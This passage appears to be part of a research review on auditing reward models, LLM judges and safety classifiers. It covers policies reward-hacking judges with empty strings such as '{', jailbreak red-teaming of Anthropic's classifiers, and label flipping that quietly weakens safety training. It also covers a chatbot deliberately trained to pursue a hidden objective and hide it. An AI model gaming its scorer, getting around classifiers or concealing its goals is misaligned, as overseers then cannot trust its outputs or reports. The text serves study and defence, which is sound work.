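Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judge only on fixed answers, without training a new policy against it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes a similar repair that researchers did test during training. The researchers searched for strings that fooled a judge and retrained the judge to reject them. The average number of undeserved passes in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses that occurred without it. But a new search found other strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

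### Two judges from 2026

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer on two open judges released in 2026, using 471 maths problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems and "True" on 0.4%, and rejected everything else. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2%, but a single opening brace, "{", on 84.7%.

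The two newer judges are much better at rejecting the famous phrase, which developers have had time to learn about, but one of them still has an equally serious flaw. An auditor who retested only that phrase would have cleared both. Both judges come from the same company, so the result may not hold for other developers' judges.

### Training as an adversary

In Zhao and colleagues' first experiment, the policy found the judge's flaw through ordinary training, without anyone attacking the judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had studied the general pattern, called *overoptimisation*, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As a policy trains against a reward model, true quality at first rises with the score, but eventually falls while the score keeps rising.

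The number of errors a scorer makes is a poor guide to how much harm they do in training, because a policy can exploit errors it can learn to trigger, but not random ones. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on a random 40% of the questions. The policy still improved from 5% to 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were right. In another, a checker gave undeserved passes to responses that contained the word "python", and the share of problems solved ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

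Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. For each flaw, they calculate its *exposure*, the number of undeserved rewards to expect in one training step:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a flaw that appears in 2% of responses and gets past the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1 (256 × 0.02 × 0.6). A flaw that appears in only 0.5% of responses but gets past the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2 (256 × 0.005 × 0.9). The policy is likely to exploit the more common flaw first, even though the judge is better at catching it.

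To test this, they taught a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to produce the 14 kinds of answer at different rates, then trained it against seven judges. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of 36 runs. The flaw with the highest exposure took over first in all 12, while the flaw that the judge accepted most often did so in only 6. In six further runs with two flaws each, the flaw with the higher exposure again took over first every time. Exposure predicts only the first takeover. In several runs, another flaw that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first one.

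All the takeovers happened on hard questions. The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which rewards a response according to how much better it scores than other responses to the same prompt. An accepted "{" therefore gains more on a hard question, where it may be the only response that passes, than on an easy one, where many correct answers also get a reward.

An auditor can measure exposure before training by sampling a few thousand responses from the policy and testing the judge on each flaw. But the auditor must already have a list of flaws, and the sample may miss very rare ones. Before Lyu and colleagues taught the policy these answers, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of them, and in three control runs the policy exploited none within 300 steps. This is only partly reassuring, because Zhao and colleagues' larger policy found "Thought Process:" without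 being taught it.

### Using a reward model to find its own failures

An auditor can look for overrated responses without waiting for a training run. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use the reward model's own scores to guide a language model as it writes. They look for bad responses that get high scores, such as harmful answers, and good responses that get low ones. They then retrain the reward model on a small number of these failures.

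They tested this on two collections of preference data about helpfulness and safety, with reward models built on Mistral-7B and Qwen-14B, among others. Robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, and the reward models performed as well as before on ordinary data. Policies trained with the corrected models relied less on spurious features, and the quality of their responses stayed similar.

The weak point of this search is that it requires a bad response to stay bad as its score rises. A response changed to score higher may really have improved, and retraining on it as a failure would teach the reward model to penalise good answers. A person should therefore read a sample of the supposed failures before anyone trains on them.

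### Which passes deserve an expensive check

Developers often have a second check that is harder to fool, such as a longer set of software tests or a human expert, but it isn't practical to run on every response. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to use a limited number of these checks during training. The scorers they audited were programs that test code, but the same reasoning applies to an LLM judge that passes or fails answers.

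In one of their two tasks, the policy wrote solutions to programming problems, and it could cheat by supplying its own tests, which the cheap scorer would then run. GRPO compared 16 responses to each problem. If k of them pass and the rest fail in the ordinary way, the strength with which training reinforces each pass is

√(15 × (16 − k) / (16 × k))

This is 3.75 if only one response passes, 0.97 if eight pass and 0 if all do. A cheating response therefore influences the policy most when few others pass, so Li and colleagues ran the expensive check on the groups with the fewest passes first, until they had covered a third of all passes.

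Li and colleagues also had to choose a reward for a response caught cheating. A pass earned 3.5 points and an ordinary failure 0.5. If a group's only pass is a cheat, lowering its reward to 0.5 makes all 16 rewards equal, and the policy learns nothing from that group. They lowered it to −2.5, as far below an ordinary failure as a pass is above it. This exactly reverses the original push toward cheating, so the policy learns to avoid it.

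About 24% of responses were cheating at the start. The table shows the share after 30 to 40 more training steps:

| Passes checked | Reward for a caught cheat | Responses that cheat |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% |
| A third, chosen individually at random | −2.5 | 46% to 56% |
| A third, in randomly chosen groups | −2.5 | 36% to 52% |
| A third, from groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | Near 0% |
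| The 8 groups with the fewest passes at each step | 0.5 | 46% |
| A tenth, from groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | 40% to 45% |

The targeted method also used about half as many checks as the random methods, because the number of passes to check fell as cheating disappeared. But it needs both the right targets and the right penalty, and a budget of a tenth was too small.

These results come from models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and runs of only 40 steps, so cheating might return in longer training. The expensive check was also reliable, and a stronger LLM judge used in its place may not be. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained against judges that reason before answering. The policies learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to measure the answers' true quality.

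### Red-team programmes for Anthropic's classifiers

Companies test safety classifiers by red-teaming, in which people try to get past the safeguards and report what they find. Anthropic has published red-teaming results for several generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The red-teamers looked mainly for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that makes the protected chatbot give detailed answers to all or nearly all of a set of forbidden questions.

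*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports on the first programme, which tested a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000. According to the company's announcement, 183 of them took part actively over two months. The paper's best estimate is that they spent 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). To succeed, a single strategy had to produce answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as those of a chatbot without safeguards, and nobody managed it. When the answers had to be similar in detail to that chatbot's, nobody got more than six.

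One report initially looked like a success, but it was caused by an error in the surrounding software, which testing the classifier alone would have missed. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, which was not statistically significant.

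In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers because an automatic grader showed them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

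That grader was itself an LLM judge, and it made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader with corrections would have changed 0.26% of all results.

Cunningham and colleagues ran further programmes on four designs, with eight questions and top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted an attack as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got more than five answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's:

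| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. It also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05%. A fairer comparison, given in the paper's table, is with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the previous generation, which refused 0.073%, so the new design reduced refusals by about a third. Its larger advantage is that it adds only about 1% to the computing needed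 to run the chatbot, compared with 23.7% for the original.

### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but failed attacks show only that the people who tried didn't find one with the time, tools and rewards they had. The 198,000 attempts on the final system weren't independent random tests, so the rule of three doesn't apply to them.

The counts of successful attacks are also too small to rank the designs reliably. If the final system were as vulnerable as the two-classifier design before it, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would be 48%. Even if it were only as good as the previous generation, that chance would be about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The questions and rewards also changed between programmes.

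The result of an audit depends as much on who attacks the system as on how often they attack. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier design, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. If Cunningham and colleagues had reported only the programme's results, the design would have appeared unbroken.

The time attackers need to succeed is a more useful result than the fact that none has succeeded. Universal attacks on the previous generation took 27 hours on average to find, by the attackers' own estimates, while the only one found against the single-classifier design took 100. One case is too few for a reliable estimate, but a delay like this can matter in practice because a company that monitors its traffic may notice someone who sets off the classifier for 100 hours. The estimate will go out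 of date as attackers get better tools.

Auditors also have to weigh resistance to attack against false alarms. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 language models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. On one type of task, the checkers written by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected every attack but accepted only 23% of the valid solutions.

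## Looking inside the scorer

An auditor who has a reward model's weights can study the calculation behind a score as well as the score. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, has mostly dealt with models that write text. A reward model is in one respect easier to analyze, because the last step of its calculation is a weighted sum.

### A score as a sum of contributions

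By the last step, the reward model has turned the question and answer into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, h contains 4,096 numbers. The score is

r = w · h + b

where w is a list of 4,096 weights and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose that h is the sum of three patterns, h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃. Each d is a *direction*, a fixed pattern of numbers that tracks one attribute, and each f is the strength of that pattern in the text. The score then splits in the same way:

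r = f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + f₃(w · d₃) + b

The number w · d is what one unit of the attribute is worth in points. Here is a made-up case with a correct but hedged answer and a wrong answer laid out as a list:

| Attribute | Points per unit | Strength in correct answer | Strength in wrong answer | Points for correct answer | Points for wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.8 | 3 | 1 | +2.4 | +0.8 |
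| List formatting | +0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Hedging | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Constant (b) | | | | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| **Score** | | | | **1.7** | **2.5** |

The wrong answer wins by 0.8 points. Without the formatting contribution, the correct answer would win by 0.7 points, and without the hedging contribution, by only 0.1. An auditor who could see only the scores would have to test several rewritten answers to learn this. The hard part in practice is finding directions that track accuracy, formatting and hedging.

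In the paper on *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, Nadaf (2026) points out other advantages. A reward model has only one output to explain, whereas a chatbot's last layer rates tens of thousands of possible next words, so an auditor has to choose which word to explain. Preference pairs also provide ready-made comparisons.

### A large contribution may not be a cause

The hidden state is also a running total, because each layer adds to it twice. In a model with 32 layers, an auditor can therefore split a score into the contributions of the 64 additions, the contribution of the original input, and the constant.

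Nadaf tested whether the components with the largest contributions also have the largest effects on the score. The test swapped one component's output between the preferred and rejected responses, reran the rest of the model and measured how much the score changed. Components with larger contributions did not tend to have larger effects. Over about 695 preference pairs, the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for a Skywork model and −0.03 for another reward model, ArmoRM. The ArmoRM figure is harder to interpret because that model combines 19 separate scores in proportions that depend on the prompt, while the library uses the average of their directions as w by default.

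A component can add little to the score directly but supply information that later layers need. It can also add a lot, while other components would compensate if it were removed. Neither problem arises at the final hidden state, because only the weighted sum comes after it. Removing a direction there changes the score by exactly that direction's contribution to the sum.

### Removing one direction

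Fein and colleagues used this to repair some of the biases they had measured. To find the direction for hedging, they took direct and hedged versions of the same answers, averaged the final hidden states of each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to a length of 1, the difference is a linear probe, p. They then removed it from every hidden state:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

Taking the weighted sum of both sides shows that the score changes by −(p · h)(w · p). If the model gives the direction no weight, w · p is zero and the score doesn't change. The auditor doesn't need to know in advance whether the model rewards the attribute or penalises it.

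This mattered for length because the oldest of the five models favoured long answers and the newer ones penalised them. After the removal, the rank correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa, the oldest model, but rose from 0.27 to 0.31 for the newer Llama-based Skywork model. The hedging probe made all five models more tolerant of hedged answers. They still favoured direct answers on questions they ranked correctly, but favoured hedged ones on questions they got wrong, as a well-calibrated scorer should. The position probe reduced the differences between answer positions in three of the five models.

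The repairs reduced general accuracy only slightly. Removing hedging alone left the models' average score on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%, while removing length alone, position alone or all three attributes together lowered it to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues report that the repaired models were statistically no worse than the originals, but their test allowed for a loss of up to 5 points, about the gap between first and fifth place on the benchmark's leaderboard.

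They also tested the length repair in best-of-64 sampling. On school maths, the average size of the correlation between length and score among answers to the same question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. For open-ended questions, they built a new probe from similar prompts instead of reusing the maths one.

Removing a direction completely can make a scorer worse. Fein and colleagues added a stated confidence of low, medium or high to answers, and measured the correlation between the highest-scoring level and whether the answer was correct. For the larger Qwen-based Skywork model, fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Llama-based Skywork model, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged. The Llama-based model's preference for confident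 statements evidently contained some information about accuracy.

Agreement with the user was even harder to correct. Removing its direction made the models less likely to favour a user's wrong answer, but they also favoured right answers less often or got worse in other ways. For example, a correct answer might get 1.5 points for being correct, with 1.0 of those points coming through a direction that also tracks agreement. Removing that direction leaves only 0.5 points, which a small preference for something else could outweigh. Fein and colleagues argue that removing a single direction can't fix a preference for particular models' writing styles either, because style is mixed up with content and affects scores differently on different prompts.

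### Features that nobody chose in advance

The auditor has to suspect an attribute before building a probe for it, but not before using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called *features*, from a list of many thousands. The auditor names a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest, usually with a language model's help. If the autoencoder was trained on the final hidden state, multiplying each feature's direction by w gives its value in points without running the reward model again. The auditor can then sort all the features by value and start with the highest and lowest.

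The rewriting is only approximate, and whatever it leaves out can affect the score without having a name. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, closed this gap by building a reward model, SARM, directly on top of the features. They cut a Llama 3 model off at its middle layer, attached a trained autoencoder's encoder, and trained a new output layer on preference pairs. Every SARM score is exactly the sum of its active features multiplied by their weights. GPT-4o named the features:

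| GPT-4o's name for the feature | Weight | A text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | A remark that some code is easy to reuse and extend |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | An offer to answer any further questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | A joke in which a bartender calls the customers sausages |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | Advice to delete the evidence of a hack |

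The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. It scored 68.4 when a random encoder of the same size replaced the trained one, so the trained features helped. An earlier Skywork model with nearly twice as many parameters scored 71.8, which suggests that a readable design needn't reduce accuracy. However, the top model in Malik and colleagues' ranking scored 84.1.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of the feature most closely tied to safety. Scores for the right responses to safety prompts rose, while scores for all other responses hardly changed. But that second group combined the wrong responses to safety prompts with a much larger number of responses on other subjects, so scores for the wrong safety responses could also have risen without visibly changing the group's overall score. An auditor would need to check whether the gap between right and wrong responses to the same prompt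 widened.

### When a feature's name is wrong

The "ethical considerations" feature also activates on the stock offer of further help that chatbots put at the end of their answers. Wang and colleagues had found that another reward model favoured Python answers ending with "Hope this helps!". SARM may have a similar bias, obscured by the feature's label. An auditor could test this by adding the closing line to some answers and checking whether both the feature's activation and the score rise.

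A more puzzling name appears in Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on a reward model for safety, then compared how active each feature was in preferred and rejected responses:

s = (activity in preferred − activity in rejected) / (activity in preferred + activity in rejected + C)

The constant C, the average total activity of a feature, keeps rare features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as tracking content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its s was +0.59, so it was much more active in the responses that the safety data marked as better. It may respond to the subject of harm, which comes up when a model explains why it won't help. Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with people's on 500 features, and more than 80% were identical. The ratings covered only how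 relevant each feature was to safety, so this check would not catch a description that reversed a feature's meaning.

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how convincing a wrong label for a model's features can look. They trained an autoencoder on a language model's hidden states for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning runs. A selected group of features separated the two sets almost perfectly. Their silhouette score was 0.79, on a scale where 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. This result could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the features detect good reasoning.

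Their checks pointed to a simpler explanation, that the features mostly tracked whether the solution was finished. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% contained a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier that saw only the length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section was closed ranked a random high-reward solution above a random low-reward one about 70% of the time. A classifier that counted words and phrases did so 83% of the time, or 75% on solutions it hadn't seen. A general-purpose autoencoder, trained on ordinary text, didn't separate the two sets at all (0.02). The 0.79 was also partly due to choosing the features and testing them on the same solutions.

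These were single small runs on a language model, not a reward model, but the check takes little enough effort to use anywhere. Before calling something a reasoning feature, an auditor can test how well length and layout predict when it activates, then put a box around a wrong answer and see whether that activates it.

### Turning features off and editing the output layer

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used autoencoders to reduce a reward model's formatting bias without retraining it. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with markdown formatting and one without. They then looked for features that were consistently more active in the formatted version, set the top ten to zero and ran the rest of the reward model's calculation.

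*Patterning in Practice* tested this on RM-Bench, which gives each response in three styles, ranging from short to long with formatting. In the Easy split, the correct response has the more elaborate style. In Normal the styles match, and in Hard the wrong response has the more elaborate style. Accuracy on Hard rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. The model that gained the most rose 10.3 points on Hard but fell 5.5 on Easy. Some loss on Easy is expected, since a model that ignores formatting can no longer use it to pick the correct response.

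The autoencoders were trained on the language model underlying these reward models, and they reproduced the reward models' hidden states poorly after the tenth layer. Sun and colleagues therefore searched only the first ten layers. They conclude that formatting features are concentrated in layers 1 to 3, but they couldn't have found any in the 22 layers they didn't search. Even in the first ten layers, replacing a hidden state with the autoencoder's version changed scores by about 0.7 to 1.1 points before they turned off any features.

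*BiasReducer* leaves the hidden states alone and changes only w. It starts from attributes named in advance, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. An autoencoder learns to detect each one from natural differences between responses and from controlled rewrites. The method then finds the direction C in which hidden states vary along with the attribute, and subtracts part of it from the output weights:

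w′ = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

With λ = 1, this has the same effect on scores as removing a probe in the direction of C from every final hidden state. The method differs from probe removal in how it finds the direction and chooses λ. It uses the λ that changes scores most without reducing accuracy on ordinary pairs too much. For each new set of responses, it also uses the scores, but not the right answers, to pick which attributes to correct.

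| Test | Average accuracy before | After editing w | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 52.5% | 60.8% | 8.3 |
| Real pairs in which people chose the plainer response | 32.8% | 50.8% | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% | 6.9 |

The largest gain brought five reward models from well below chance to about chance. So they had mostly stopped choosing the more elaborate response, but hadn't become good at recognising the one people preferred.

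Editing w along the autoencoder's own directions improved results by only about half a point on each test. A feature that detects length reasonably well can therefore be a poor guide to how length affects the score. Detection was also imperfect. The correlation between each feature and its attribute averaged 0.55, though this was higher than the 0.26 for an ordinary autoencoder.

The edit also changed what policies learned. A 4-billion-parameter chatbot's answers grew from 274 to 331 words when it was trained with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 found sycophancy in 4% of the answers after training with the edited model, compared with 8% with the original, and rated their quality slightly higher. A second chatbot's answers were also shorter and less sycophantic with the edited model, and their quality didn't change. The edit could reduce sycophancy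 and still fail on user agreement, because there Fein and colleagues checked whether the models still sided with users who were right.

### Tracing a bias to the training data

Auditors can also use features to trace what a reward model learned to specific training examples. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features that GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety and used them to rank about 102,000 preference pairs. They flipped the labels of the pairs that most strongly favoured safe behaviour, trained new reward models and tested them on the first version of RewardBench. The original 1-billion-parameter model scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on chat.

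| How they chose the labels to flip | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Chat, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2 | 91.9 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the gap between the two responses' scores | 89.9 | 88.8 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By safety features | 83.1 | 89.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Flipping about 500 labels was enough to lower the safety score by 9 points without affecting chat. This is good evidence that the features together identify the pairs the scorer learns safety from, even if the individual features are poorly named. A saboteur could also use this method, and a test of general quality would not detect it.

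Removing the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2. This gain is less impressive given that flipping 0.5% of labels at random, which shouldn't help, also seemed to raise the score by 0.9 points.

*Patterning in Practice* approaches the data from the other end, starting with a bias on a benchmark and asking which training pairs are responsible. It creates many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model that still fit the training data well. For each training pair, it then checks how errors on that pair vary with errors on the benchmark:

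susceptibility = −Cov(benchmark error, error on the pair − average training error)

If copies that do better on a pair tend to do worse on RM-Bench Hard, the susceptibility is positive, and giving that pair more weight in training should worsen the model's performance on Hard. The method uses these susceptibilities to calculate a new weight for each of 74,508 pairs and retrains the reward model. It reverses the label of any pair whose new weight is negative, which was the case for 5.3% of the pairs.

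Accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6% and RewardBench 2 from 77.4% to 76.0%. The gain on Hard was 36 points for chat but almost zero for code. The largest drop was 44.1 points on Easy, for harmless requests that a chatbot should answer.

Because the method changed the weights of individual training pairs, the researchers could look for the cause of the loss in those pairs. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. The method had cut their average weight to 0.27, apparently because they favored longer responses, although they also taught the scorer to favor answering harmless questions. Resetting these weights to 1 and retraining reduced the 44.1-point loss to 13.3 points and preserved the gain on Hard. This is stronger evidence than a plausible feature name because retraining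 had the effect that the explanation predicted.

A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject, avoided most of the damage without this repair but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. The calculations took about 2,000 hours on top-end graphics processors, not counting the retraining. Reusing the weights raised scores on Hard by 16.0 points for a smaller model and 13.6 for a larger one in the same family, but by only 2.8 for a Llama model. Neither benchmark was an independent test, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings.

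### Applying the same tools to classifiers and judges

The arithmetic carries over to any safety classifier that ends in a linear layer, since the number it compares with its threshold comes from the same kind of sum. It also works for a judge that answers YES or NO. A language model gives each possible next word a list of weights, u, so

ln(P(YES) / P(NO)) = (u_YES − u_NO) · h

The difference between the two lists serves as w. An auditor could use it to study the flaw that Feng and colleagues found, in which a short refusal hides harmful text from a classifier. The auditor would average the hidden states of harmful responses with the refusal and without it, then subtract the second average from the first to get a direction. The product of this direction with w would show how far the refusal pushes the verdict towards "harmless".

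Removing that direction could discard useful evidence, because a refusal with nothing harmful after it is a sign of a harmless response. Refusals may be as hard to separate from that evidence as agreement is in reward models. For a judge that writes out its reasons first, the sum covers only the final word. The reasons affect the verdict through the hidden state, so splitting the sum doesn't show which sentence mattered.

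### Has inspection found new flaws?

Researchers have mostly used inspection to explain and repair flaws they already knew about. Fein and colleagues, who first reported position bias in reward models, found it by comparing scores and used a probe only to reduce it. Sun and colleagues set out to fix formatting bias, and *BiasReducer* needs a list of attributes in advance. In *Patterning in Practice*, a benchmark revealed the damage on harmless requests, and the training weights then explained it.

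The clearest discovery in these studies was a mundane data error. The susceptibility method gave exactly the same values for 2,504 training pairs. The software had cut these texts off before the end of the prompt, so the two texts in each pair were identical and the model could learn nothing from them. A simple search for duplicates would also have found them, but nobody had thought to run one.

Inspection could in principle be better at finding the rare flaws that random tests miss, because how many points a feature is worth doesn't depend on how often it is active. But the autoencoder has to learn the feature first, and it is unlikely to learn one that hardly ever appears in its training texts.

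A feature would count as a discovery only if it led auditors to a flaw that nobody had listed and tests on edited answers then confirmed that flaw. SARM's reward for offering further help would be a candidate if adding such an offer to a wrong answer could raise its score above that of a correct one.

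## Tests with deliberately planted flaws

An audit that finds no flaws is reassuring only if its method would probably have found them if there were any. To test a method, researchers plant a flaw in a system and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

Suppose an auditor starts out thinking that a reward model has a serious bias with probability p, and uses a method that finds such biases a share s of the time. If the method finds nothing, and never raises a false alarm, the remaining probability of a bias is

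p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

If the probability that a model has a bias is 50% before the audit, a clean result from a method that finds 90% of biases lowers it to 9%. A clean result from a method that finds 10% lowers it only to 47%, so the audit was hardly worth running.

A planted-flaw test estimates s, the audit's detection rate. One team trains a flaw into a model and confirms that the model learned it, since training doesn't guarantee this. A second team audits the system without knowing what the first team did, and the first team grades the report. A precise estimate needs many planted flaws. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated auditor that found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 89% for the detection rate.

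### Biases injected into a reward model

One simple way to plant a bias in a reward model is to have a program detect an attribute of an answer and add points to the score. Wang and colleagues used this method to test the first step of their automated search, in which a language model reads scored answers and suggests biases. They chose three attributes that a program can recognise from the text: an opening word such as "Sure", section headings, and lists.

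The search compares a reward model with a judge, so the researchers used one reward model in both roles. If an answer had the attribute, they added b points to the reward model's score and subtracted b points from the judge's score. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them.

The language model often suggested the right attribute even when the noise was much larger than b. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model wasn't relying strictly on the scores. It may have listed whatever stood out in the answers. That is acceptable in a first step, because later steps test every suggestion. But if so, the correct suggestions are not strong evidence that the search can detect weak biases.

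The language model did best when many of the answers had the attribute and many didn't. These results are rough because each condition had only ten trials, and even ten successes would be compatible with a true rate of 72%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive biases. The test supports this for familiar attributes such as lists, but not for strange ones. Triple spaces, their most surprising discovery, appeared in none of the ordinary answers they checked, and the test left out the later search rounds that led to this discovery. A better test would inject a bias towards something equally odd and run the whole search.

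### A chatbot trained on 52 invented biases

The best-known planted-flaw test used a chatbot instead of a scorer. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, described how a team at Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it had learned that reward models rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it. The training had three parts:

1. **Teaching the biases.** Another model wrote about 520,000 documents, including news articles, paper abstracts and company memos, about a fictional Oxford study of reward models. The study had supposedly found 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Haiku trained on these documents.
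2. **Rewarding their use.** Haiku then trained on about 74,000 responses, many of which exploited the biases. Reinforcement learning followed, with a program that rewarded 47 of the 52 biases in place of a real reward model.
3. **Teaching concealment.** A quarter of the prompts in reinforcement learning tried to make the model explain its behaviour, and the program heavily penalised any mention of reward model biases. Under new prompts of this kind, the share of responses that discussed the biases fell from 39% to 3%.

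The team needed to know whether the model had learned a general objective or only 47 separate habits. They had therefore held back five biases, which appeared in the documents but never earned a reward, and had removed imitation examples in which those five could have applied. They then measured how often the model exploited each bias when it had the opportunity:

| Stage of training | 47 rewarded biases | 5 unrewarded biases |
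|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitating the responses | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The first row is above zero because some ordinary answers happen to fit a bias, such as a cake recipe that includes chocolate. The last row is good evidence of a general objective, since the unrewarded biases rose even more than the rewarded ones.

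A second check used biases that weren't in the documents. The model read several news articles, one of which reported, for example, that reward models favour unnecessary code blocks, and then answered a question about a different article. It adopted the reported preference more often when the article attributed it to reward models than to other groups, such as mathematicians. The original Haiku showed almost no such difference. Models given the rest of the training without the documents exploited unrewarded and new biases much less, so the invented facts contributed to the behaviour.

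### Four teams investigate

Four teams then audited the model without knowing how it had been trained. They had to explain one odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. This habit was one of the five unrewarded biases, so the later training data contained no examples of it. To succeed, a team had to attribute the habit to reward model biases and identify more than 90% of the 52 biases.

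| Team | Access | Main method | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder features | 1.5 | 1.5 | Succeeded |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Features, plus replies that the auditors began themselves | 11 | 31 | Succeeded |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Replies that the auditors began themselves, then keyword searches | 6 | 10 | Succeeded |
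| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Questioning | Over 14 | Over 70 | Failed |

The hours given for the first three teams are the time they took to find the documents about reward models. They could then easily get the full list by searching the data or asking the model about the Oxford study. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

Team 1 succeeded because one researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through almost 200 of the most active features until he found one that responded to documents about reward model biases. Team 3 began the model's replies with a supposedly private note ending "I should remember not to mention" and let the model continue. Among hundreds of continuations, the team noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study.

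The ranking of the teams is weak evidence about how well their methods work. Teams 1 and 2 were originally a single team, which Marks et al. split after one researcher solved the puzzle before most of his colleagues had woken up. An earlier tester with the same access had failed after nine hours of work on a prototype.

Team 1 could also have used a simpler tool. Marks and colleagues later used a small, separate language model to search the training data for text similar in meaning to the researcher's sentence. One of the invented documents ranked 20th in the results, although such documents made up only 1 in 10,000 of the texts. This search doesn't use the audited model, so Team 1's result doesn't prove that features revealed something hidden inside that model. Features did do better when the input was a recipe with unwanted chocolate. A search of the data mostly found other recipes, while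 the active features included ones for reward model biases.

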